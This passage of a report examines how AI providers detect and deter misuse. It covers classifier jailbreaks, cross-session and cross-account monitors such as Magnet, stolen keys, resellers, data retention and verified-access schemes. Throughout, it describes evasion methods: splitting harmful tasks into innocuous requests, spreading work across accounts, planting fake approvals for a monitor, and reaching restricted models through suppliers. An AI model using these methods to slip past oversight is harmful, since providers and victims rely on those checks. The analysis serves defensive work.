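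Outside companies have tested Fable 5.1 too. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try to get useful answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It succeeded with only two, both dual-use.

Whether testers find a jailbreak depends partly on who they are. Nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found a jailbreak that got an earlier two-stage system to answer all eight weapons questions in full, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

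When someone gets past a classifier, the provider can add similar attacks to the training data and retrain it. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against new models to check that fixed weaknesses haven't returned. Anthropic invites outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports.

Repairing a classifier can make it worse for legitimate users. The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, for example, was worse for legitimate programmers. Anthropic also found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same flaws that the jailbreak had got Fable 5 to identify, so the repair blocked something that an attacker could have got elsewhere.

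Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 to help decide which jailbreaks matter most. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. In one of the scale's examples, a jailbreak makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

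Trajectory Labs, the most successful outside tester of Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours trying to produce exploits for publicly known flaws and never got a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers hardly had to fool the classifiers because they split the job into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small utility. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. The classifiers blocked the testers when they stated their goal, but in these sessions they never gave Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim.

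## Detecting misuse spread over many sessions and accounts

A classifier can't detect an attacker's aim from a conversation that doesn't reveal it, and real attackers can hide their aims as well as Trajectory Labs' testers did. The provider may still be able to infer the aim from several conversations if it can tell which ones belong together.

### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Suppose a harmful product has four parts, and 5% of a provider's legitimate users ask for any given part each month. Of the provider's million users, 100 are malicious and ask for all four parts. If the provider flags everyone who asks for one particular part, it flags about 50,000 people, of whom only 0.2% are malicious. If it flags only people who ask for all four, it flags the 100 malicious users and about six legitimate ones, assuming legitimate users' requests for the parts are independent.

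Legitimate requests are rarely that independent, because most jobs involve several related tasks. If 1% of users have work that calls for all four parts, the provider flags about 10,000 innocent people, and 1% of its flags are correct. That is five times better than before, but still far too inaccurate to justify banning anyone.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives a more realistic example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. These questions could come from an intruder or from a hired security tester, who might ask all of them in a week. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls such messages "contextually harmful" and points out that nobody can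 give a monitor a complete list of harmful aims in advance.

How much a monitor can find depends on how much it examines together:

| What the monitor examines | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One request | An openly harmful request | An aim stated elsewhere |
| One session | A task that turns harmful over several messages | Work continued in other sessions |
| One account | Parts of an attack collected over weeks | One person with several accounts, or several people sharing one |
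| Linked accounts | Coordinated use of many accounts | Accounts with no visible connection |
| Several companies' records | An operation that uses several providers | Work on open-weight models |

### The Iranian spyware case

In GTG-30006, an operation described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, an Iranian threat actor did much of the work in small pieces. The actor used free Claude accounts, spread over 16 one-person organisations, to build spyware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. Some of the pages were disguised as tools for getting around censorship. The spyware could record what victims typed and copy the passwords saved in their browsers.

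Claude refused nine out of ten requests whose text was openly malicious. Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent in later, smaller sessions, where the work looked like ordinary web development. Anthropic does not say what share of the whole project Claude refused, but it was probably much lower, since the threat actor obtained a set of spyware components.

The case doesn't show how much the smaller sessions helped, because the requests also became more innocently worded. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) separated the two effects by giving nine models the same subtasks in different ways. When all the subtasks were in one prompt, the models produced at least half of the harmful product in 18.7% of runs. The figure was 26% when the subtasks came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own session. Since the subtasks were the same, the difference must come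 from how much of the job the model could see.

Not all models have this weakness. Separate sessions made little difference to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not produce a phishing page or email under any condition. The experiment covered only two products, a phishing kit and a simple incendiary weapon. It is good evidence that some models have the weakness, but it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

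### Summaries and scores for whole accounts

A busy coding account can produce millions of words in a month, so a provider can't reread all of them whenever a new message arrives. One solution is to work from summaries. Clio, a system Anthropic introduced in December 2024, uses a model to summarize each conversation without personal details, then groups similar summaries and has a model describe each group. Without reading any of the conversations, an analyst might notice from the groups that hundreds of accounts are writing the same kind of advertising text.

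Later systems also summarise each of a user's sessions and then summarise those summaries, giving investigators an overview they can read in a few minutes. Anthropic produced a summary of activity for each of the 832 banned accounts in its study.

A model that summarizes sessions has to leave details out before anyone knows which ones will matter. "Built a login page" may be a fair summary of a session, but it omits the name of the bank on the page. That name might be the only thing connecting the session to a suspicious email the same user wrote a week later.

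Scoring an account takes less effort than reading about its activity, but simple scores can be misleading. Suppose a programmer has 1,000 sessions in a month and 1% are wrongly flagged as suspicious, while an attacker has 20 sessions and half are flagged. Both have ten flagged sessions, so a score that counts them can't distinguish the two users. A score based on the share of flagged sessions can, but it falls if the attacker also uses the account for a lot of harmless work.

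Isak and Dressman designed their detector, also called Magnet, to avoid this problem. Experts first list the components of each attack they want to detect. A model then reads the replies from each session and records which of those components the user obtained. If v₁ is the set from the first session, v₂ the set from the next, and so on, the user's total is the union of all the sets:

V = v₁ ∪ v₂ ∪ … ∪ vₙ

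Repeats and harmless sessions don't change V. Magnet flags the user when V contains a large enough share of the components of any listed attack. It uses only what the model produced, not the user's explanations, which are easy to invent.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a detector that judged each session separately and one that picked out a user's 20 most suspicious messages and judged them together. The test had 336 scenarios, and the published percentages imply these results for an even split between attacks and harmless cases:

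| Detector | Attacks caught, of 168 | Recall | False alarms, of 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 | 44.6% | 3 |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 72.0% | 7 |
| Magnet | 126 | 75.0% | 6 |

Looking across sessions clearly helped a lot. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the 20-message detector, which is too few to show that its design is better. Magnet gets more support from a further test, in which the researchers filled the history with 25 copies of one session's messages. Its recall fell from 73% to 66%, while the 20-message detector's fell from 59% to 43%.

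Magnet's false alarms are a bigger problem than they look in the table. It flagged 6 of the 168 harmless cases, or 3.6%, which would be about 36,000 innocent people among a million users. Ordinary users might set off fewer alarms, since the harmless cases included failed attacks as well as real ChatGPT conversations. But misuse is so rare that most of Magnet's flags could be false even at a hundredth of that rate.

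Magnet's total also never shrinks. Over a couple of years, a freelance web developer could legitimately collect login forms, email templates and hosting instructions for a dozen clients, which together look like the components of a phishing kit. The provider could make older components expire, but would then miss attackers who work slowly. Magnet can't detect an attack that the experts didn't list, and it relies on each person having only one account.

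### Comparing strangers' requests

A monitor that looks for similar requests across all accounts can work without evidence that two accounts belong to the same person. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built one that checks requests while users wait for a response (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). It keeps a running set of groups of past conversations and compares each new request with those groups, because regrouping every conversation each time would be too slow.

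A conventional monitor first gives the request a suspicion score. Another model turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares this list, e, with the centre of each group, c, by calculating

e · c

which is larger the more alike they are. The request joins the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough. A language model reads related conversations together only if the request looks suspicious by itself or the group has collected enough moderately suspicious ones. About 99% of requests never need this slower check and take hardly any longer than they would with a conventional monitor.

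Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on hacking exercises that a group of agents had divided between simulated accounts. The exercises were hidden among harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A conventional monitor caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and the conventional monitor caught 55%, and each interrupted about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

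The improvement is modest, and the test was easier than real monitoring. Real misuse is much rarer than one conversation in 100. An attack also counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, which wouldn't necessarily stop the attack. To catch 85% of attacks at the harder setting, the monitor interrupted 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.0% for the conventional monitor. Anthropic's best weapons classifier flags only 0.05% of traffic. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a better model would probably make fewer mistakes. For now, this kind of system seems more useful for choosing what to investigate than for refusing requests automatically.

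Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that one attack could be split between neighbouring groups, which delayed its detection, so Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to check several related groups together. The testers also planted false evidence, such as fake approvals, for the language model to read, and the monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions. To the researchers' surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who found a promising one tried variations of it from several accounts.

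Brown and colleagues write that their monitor doesn't solve the problem, and that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguise can still get part of a task done. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) had similarly found that tasks divided into parts often got past a monitor that examined many conversations together. However, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that agents typically do lesser harm, such as taking login credentials, several requests before the one that completes the plan. A monitor can therefore sometimes detect misuse without reconstructing the whole plan.

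### Linking accounts and following leads

Providers also link accounts by how people pay, where they connect from and when they are active. The best-documented examples involve distillation, or training one model on another's answers. This is a normal technique, but it breaks a provider's rules when a competitor does it secretly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

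That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which wouldn't stand out for a regular user. A typical prompt, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, was also unremarkable. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of the same prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

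Distillation is easier to detect this way than most cyberattacks because it requires a very large number of similar requests, whereas a spy with five accounts may never repeat a prompt. Links between accounts can also be misleading, since thousands of strangers may share a university's network or a commercial VPN, and a family may share a bank card. A shared card is stronger evidence of a connection than a shared VPN, but neither shows what the users intend.

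Human investigators can make better use of weak evidence because they usually start from a lead. Suppose one account in 10,000 is malicious. A clue that is 20 times as common among malicious accounts raises the chance that an account is malicious to only 0.2%. Now suppose an account shares a payment card with one the provider has already banned, which gives it a one in three chance of being malicious. The same clue raises that chance to 91%. An investigator can therefore reasonably act on evidence that would be useless for searching through all accounts.

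An investigation can start from a single blocked request. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. Investigators traced it to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days. Linking accounts lets a provider close many at once, but doesn't stop the same person from opening more.

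### When the account belongs to someone else

Linking accounts helps less against stolen API keys. The hacktivist GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign using keys that companies had accidentally exposed in public software packages. The hacktivist rotated through the keys, so the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The hacktivist tracked 42 organisations as targets and gained internal access to at least 14.

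If the owner of a stolen key normally sends 200,000 requests a day, give or take 10%, an attacker who adds 5,000 raises the total by 2.5%, well within the usual variation. An attacker who uses several keys also leaves only part of the attack in each owner's account. A detector like Magnet would add the attacker's components to the owner's, and might flag the victim.

A provider is more likely to spot a stolen key by looking at the kind of work than the amount. A hotel chain's booking assistant has no reason to start testing other companies' servers, so even 50 such requests a day are suspicious. The same requests are much weaker evidence of theft if the key belongs to a security company. The key's owner can also check whether its own software sent the requests, which the provider can't do. Once the theft is clear, cancelling the key is usually better than banning the account, since a ban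 could shut down the victim's product.

Some attackers use a stolen key long enough for a provider to notice such a change. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one company's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Other attackers move faster. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who tricked an AI company's test system into revealing its keys, switched to the stolen keys while still attacking that company. A follow-on campaign then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days.

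### Resellers

An unauthorised reseller buys or steals access to a model and sells it on, often to people in countries the provider doesn't serve. Anthropic found one relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A provider that combines everything such an account has obtained may infer an attack that none of the customers was planning. Bigger resellers can also spread one customer's requests across many accounts. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation requests mixed in with other customers' traffic.

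Other companies have the same problem. Computer Weekly quotes an OpenAI memo from February 2026 that describes networks of unauthorised resellers as a way for "bad actors to obfuscate" their activity. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and America's cyber defence agency, CISA, warned about resellers known as transfer stations. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that Chinese companies used these and other routes to spread their use across several American providers.

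Unauthorised resale breaks a provider's rules whatever the customers are doing, so the provider may not need to distinguish between a reseller's customers. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against all of them together, but this may not stop the organisation. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic can also require suspected resellers to verify their identity.

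The approach doesn't work for legitimate businesses that build products on a model and send all their users' requests through one account. The provider can't ban a popular writing app because one of its users is a fraudster. It needs the app's operator to tell its users apart, for example by attaching a code to each user's requests, and to remove the fraudster.

### What companies can tell each other

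Someone who uses three providers' models may look harmless to each of them. If one company bans a user and shares their email address, payment details or web domains, the others can check whether they have the same user and review the activity themselves, without exchanging customers' conversations.

Sharing information between providers has worked in practice. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had used a report published by Anthropic to connect an influence operation with an actor it had banned the year before. Anthropic's evidence against the distillers came partly from other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. However, sharing only helps find people who leave matching details with different providers. It may miss someone who uses a different email address, payment card and network for each one.

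Providers also share information through a formal channel, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats to the models, including threat actors; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

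According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their safeguards as a result. The Forum gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how much this has helped. The information-sharing agreement also seems poorly suited to fraud, because it defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. A romance scammer who uses a paid account to request translations does neither. Companies can still share such cases directly, as Anthropic did with the dating apps.

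The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less information if they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors, so it wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from legally required incident reports. The Forum has some self-interest in this, since its members would have to file those reports. But the worry is reasonable, because the risk of a fine gives a company good reason not to disclose a near miss. The Forum plans to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership, which could help, since threat actors can use those companies' models too.

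### The cost of keeping records

A provider can compare today's request with last week's only if it keeps some record of last week's. That is a problem for businesses that use models on medical files, legal documents or unreleased products. Many had zero data retention agreements, under which the provider deletes requests and replies once it has processed them.

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse is detectable only across many requests, so the company keeps requests and replies for at least 30 days. It then deletes them unless it needs them for a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Automated systems review the records by default. Forrester reports that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, that Anthropic doesn't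 train models on the retained data, and that it logs any access by staff. According to Axios, Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and thought it could seriously hurt its business.

The people with the most to lose from stored conversations may be third parties who never signed an agreement with the provider. When Anthropic investigated distillation by Xiaomi, it found that Xiaomi had been feeding its own users' conversations to Claude, including the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people who had no reason to think Anthropic would receive any of it. Any store of conversations will contain data about people like this, and a theft or court order could expose all of it at once.

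However, exempting some customers leaves a gap. The platform for life scientists used a zero-retention service to hide its content. After Anthropic banned the operator's accounts, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention. Even a respectable partner may not know what its customers are doing.

Keeping conversations for thirty days is also a compromise. The records never cover the whole of an operation that lasts several months, and if another company sends a warning two months after an attack, the relevant conversations may already be gone. A provider could delete the conversations and keep only a short list of what each user obtained, as Magnet does. That would expose much less private text, but a user wrongly listed as having obtained a phishing kit would have no conversation left to disprove it.

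### Monitoring without reading

Providers are trying to detect patterns of misuse without holding customers' conversations in a form their staff can read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in August. Conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys only the customer has. Automated systems look for misuse across related requests, and OpenAI receives only the type of risk and its severity. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned a wider rollout starting in September.

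Anthropic soon softened its own data retention rule. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes the company's promise of "complete privacy". In November, Anthropic was still describing a phased launch and offering eligible businesses zero retention in the meantime. During that period, its cross-session monitoring of those businesses is weaker, although its real-time classifiers still check every request.

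These schemes are for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's scheme changes nothing for people with ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions, who never had zero data retention.

If the schemes work as described, they make automated monitoring much less intrusive. OpenAI hasn't said in its announcement how much misuse its system catches or how often it raises a false alarm, and both matter more than usual here because staff can't read the conversation to check. An investigator who learns only that a customer's account has a severe cyber alert can't tell whether the customer is a criminal or a security team practising for an attack. OpenAI lets customers appeal by choosing to share relevant information, so a company flagged by mistake may have to hand over some of the material it wanted to keep private.

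## Deciding access by who is asking

A provider can interpret a severe cyber alert more easily if it already knows that the account belongs to a security team. In trusted access schemes, users show in advance who they are and what work they do, and the provider relaxes some of its safeguards for them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models block most cyber work because the same abilities serve defenders and attackers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who gets to use them.

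Suppose 40 malicious users and 1,998 legitimate ones send a provider the same request, so about 2% of the senders are malicious. They all apply for trusted access, and the provider's checks admit 90% of the legitimate applicants and 5% of the malicious ones. The provider then helps about 1,800 legitimate users and two malicious ones, so about 0.1% of the people it helps are malicious.

A demanding application can do some harm if it discourages defenders more than attackers. For example, if the paperwork deters three quarters of the legitimate users but none of the attackers, the share of attackers among those admitted rises to about 0.4%.

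### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI began with a pilot in February 2026, announced alongside GPT-5.3-Codex in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two levels. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and investigating break-ins. Red also covers developing exploits and carrying out authorised attacks on an organisation's systems.

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. The steps, according to OpenAI, are:

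1. The applicant sets up at least two secure ways to sign in, including a physical security key, a small device that a thief can't copy from a distance.
2. The applicant completes an identity check. Biometric Update reports that this involves a government ID and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device.
3. OpenAI decides, and may say no to someone who has completed every step.

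OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. An organisation describes its work on a form, and Persona, an identity-checking company, verifies the business. OpenAI then runs its own checks. Once approved, the organisation must still turn on access for particular staff or projects. Red requires separate approval and a central login system for staff. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval and normally accepts API requests only from network addresses on an agreed list.

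Blue gives independent researchers less access than OpenAI's test results suggest. Astra completed 92% of one set of defensive tasks under Blue, but OpenAI now relaxes Astra's safeguards for Blue users only if their organisation also has Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself, and individuals can't apply for Red. Independent researchers can therefore get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but not from the company's best public model.

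OpenAI's terms for trusted access still forbid unauthorised break-ins, credential theft and denial-of-service attacks, as well as sharing or selling access. Customers must report suspected theft of their credentials at once and cover third-party claims if someone breaks the terms through their account. OpenAI continues to monitor approved users and accepts that the scheme can't prevent all misuse.

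### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic's lowest level, Defense Access, is open to individuals and organisations on paid plans. Individuals must show a physical photo ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also confirm that staff use a second factor to log in and that they replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require logins that resist phishing and will no longer accept long-lived API keys.

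Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with permission. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can instead show a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. All applicants at this level must confirm that they run background checks on staff. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays.

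Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and normally allows up to 25 users per organisation, compared with 75 for Red Team Access. The outright bans, such as the one on extortion, apply at every access level, as does the ban on requests with a stated malicious purpose. Approval does not change the safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

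By default, members must let Anthropic retain their data and have people review automated safety flags, though some organisations are exempt. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. An approval email from September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limits the customer to the uses in the application and reserves the right to withdraw access. A monitor can then compare the customer's activity with its application, which would be evidence of misuse if, for example, a team approved to analyse malware started scanning strangers' networks.

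### Google's scheme and the numbers enrolled

Google launched its Fairwind Program in September 2026 for organisations only, starting with governments, essential services and major technology platforms. Members get a specialised cyber model and an agent that finds and repairs flaws. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the company examines applicants' security history and record of ethical work, and members must track how employees use the model. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team. Google had published no selection criteria for an earlier restricted model in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

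| Scheme | Who may apply | Main purpose | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work | Physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI, Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks and exploit research | Separate approval |
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work | Data retention by default |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Evidence of professional testing |
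| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | Attacks on critical systems, with permission | Review with the US government |
| Google, Fairwind | Organisations | Finding and fixing flaws | Background check on the organisation |

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) reports that Fairwind has more than 650 partners. Anthropic's separate Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026). These figures measure different things, and none shows how many applicants each company turned away or how many attackers it let in.

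### Identity checks on ordinary accounts

People who never apply for trusted access may also have to identify themselves. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask users for ID when they use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety reasons. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks for government ID and makes no exceptions.

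Identity checks are most useful against people who need many accounts. If getting past one check costs $20, a reseller with 20,000 fraudulent accounts would spend $400,000, while a spy with five accounts would spend $100. The check also connects an account to a name, which may help investigators link it to other accounts.

However, the name may belong to someone else. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who stole keys from an AI company's test system, also automated the creation of verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. In another scheme, the criminal used a fake page to trick people into completing a real identity check, then took over the verified session. Both methods defeated the kind of check that AI providers are now adopting, though Anthropic doesn't report that either worked against its own checks.

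### What follows a confirmed case

A provider that has confirmed misuse usually bans the accounts first. This stops the model's help at once, but it doesn't remove the attacker from a victim's network or retrieve stolen data. The victim has to do that, and may not know about the break-in until the provider warns them. In the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic banned accounts and also contacted victims, other companies and government authorities.

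Some victims are hard to reach. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates broke into a software company and took data from about 200 of its customers. Warning the software company would have protected those customers only if the company passed the warning on.

Sharing evidence with other providers matters most when an attacker can switch to another provider. GTG-50020's stolen keys belonged to accounts with several AI providers, so Anthropic could cancel only some of them. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic regularly shares technical traces and findings with industry and government. Anthropic also uses evidence from banned accounts to improve its classifiers, so even a ban that barely slows an attacker can help catch later ones.

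Authorities can make arrests and seize servers, which a provider can't. But they depend on cooperation from the country where the attacker lives, and a government is unlikely to arrest its own spies.

Banned users come back through new accounts, stolen keys and unauthorised resellers. Once GTG-50020 was using a victim's keys, banning the criminal's own account would have made little difference. Bans are still useful because each return costs users money and gives the provider another chance to recognise them. Bans work best on accounts that are hard to replace, and verified accounts are harder to replace than most.

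### Reaching restricted models through somebody else

Verified accounts are also worth stealing. Anthropic has seen groups seek access to restricted models through trusted access schemes, suppliers and outside companies that evaluate them.

The criminal known as GTG-50020 first targeted hotel booking and financial companies, in one case demanding between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of stolen data. The criminal then targeted AI companies to try to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic counted more than a dozen different approaches, all of which failed. The criminal attacked about thirty AI companies by repeating one successful method with small changes, so a weakness shared by many suppliers could have exposed them all.

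Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview, a restricted model, on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through an outside supplier's systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for hacking. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) notes that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

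The two cases involve different routes and probably different defences, so GTG-50020's failure doesn't show that Anthropic had solved the problem. The Mythos case is better evidence about the weak point, because Anthropic could have checked every approved customer perfectly and still missed people who came in through a supplier.

Physical keys and short-lived API keys make theft harder. If API keys had expired after seven days, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates could have used one stolen key for at most one week instead of three. But some attackers take over a company's cloud systems within hours, so even one day can be too long. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that if users don't need the physical key for every request, a thief can still steal a session after the user logs in. Requiring the physical key every time would prevent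 that, but would make automated work almost impossible.

### Who is left out

A large bank can produce certificates, background checks and a named testing team more easily than a freelancer. The schemes admit some individuals, but only to their lower levels. Small organisations are also at a disadvantage because they often hire outsiders to do their security work. Anthropic requires members of its scheme to get separate approval before they serve clients. OpenAI doesn't allow client work under ordinary Daybreak access and directs companies to a partner scheme.

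Providers have mainly replied by offering help directly. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it hopes organisations will use within six months. It is prioritising water systems, community banks, local governments and others with few security staff, starting in the United States. Anthropic (2026) offers free scans to open-source projects and is sending engineers to help protect systems such as power grids. This should help many organisations that can't pay, and open-source volunteers don't need to become AI experts to use a free scan.

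People in some countries can't get access even if they can pay for it. OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region, and SecurityBrief US reports that the company is tightening restrictions on high-risk places and organisations. The attacker who built spyware in Iran with free Claude accounts didn't need verification, but a researcher there who wanted to analyse that spyware would presumably struggle to get verified.

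Providers have a reasonable case for excluding places where they can't check documents or where a government could force approved users to hand over their access. But excluding these places does more to protect the provider's model than to protect the people there, who may need open-weight models instead. OpenAI expects advanced cyber abilities to spread beyond a few American companies before long. Restrictions can therefore delay attackers, and the delay helps most if defenders can use the time.

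### Who decides

These schemes also let companies decide who counts as a legitimate defender. OpenAI may suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund, and its support staff can't explain or reverse a failed identity check. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days.

Helton compares the arrangement to banks' checks on customers and wonders whether the motive is safety or protection from lawsuits. Either motive could produce the same checks. It matters more that banks, unlike AI companies, work under detailed public rules and government supervision. An AI company can refuse access to a competitor's security team, or to a researcher who has embarrassed it, and outsiders can't tell why. These schemes' rules contain no evidence that providers do this, but the rules make it hard to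 detect.

Providers reply that they are responsible for their own products and that someone has to decide. They also have reason not to explain every refusal, since a fraudster could use the explanation to prepare a better application. An independent reviewer could see the reasons without publishing them. Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence improves on unpublished criteria because applicants can at least see what they lack.

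Government involvement may help Anthropic identify people who have permission to attack a power grid, but it also gives the US government a say in which foreign organisations may test their own infrastructure with the best tools.

A company's errors can also cause people who followed its instructions to lose access. OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again. It did not say that any of them had misused the access.

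### Anonymous users

Identity checks make anonymous use harder, including for people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A dissident, for example, might want to examine spyware on a phone without giving a passport to an American company. Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID and selfie, that neither company uses them to train Claude, and that it shares the data only with its fraud-prevention partners or in response to valid legal demands. These rules limit how many people see the documents, but Anthropic can still look up the records when it needs to, and a court may be able to demand them.

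These checks have made anonymity less dependable. Most ordinary use doesn't require a passport, but users can't know in advance whether a provider will ask for one. People with the most to fear from being identified may therefore avoid a useful tool, while a criminal with someone else's ID has less to lose. Providers can reduce this problem by asking for ID only when the answer would change what they allow, and by leaving basic defensive help open to everyone.

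### Whether verification could work for fraud

Anthropic's usage policy names verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but not for work that resembles fraud. A programme for that work would be hard to design. Security testers have certificates, clients and public records of their discoveries, but there is no shared professional register for people who write persuasive messages to strangers, who include estate agents, charities, shops and people on dating sites.

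A business check wouldn't separate them from fraudsters either. The company behind the fake dating apps was a real app studio, and Date Bait was organised like a sales business. To recognise either as fraudulent, a provider would have needed to know how it treated its customers, which a registration number doesn't show.

The number of people to check is another obstacle. Suppose a provider has a million business users, of whom 1,000 are fraudsters. A check that stops 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly fails 2% of the honest businesses would exclude 900 fraudsters and about 20,000 honest businesses. Because scammers use the ordinary model for translation and letter-writing, the check would have to control access to that model. Honest businesses that failed would therefore lose it, whereas a security tester who fails a cyber check can still use it.

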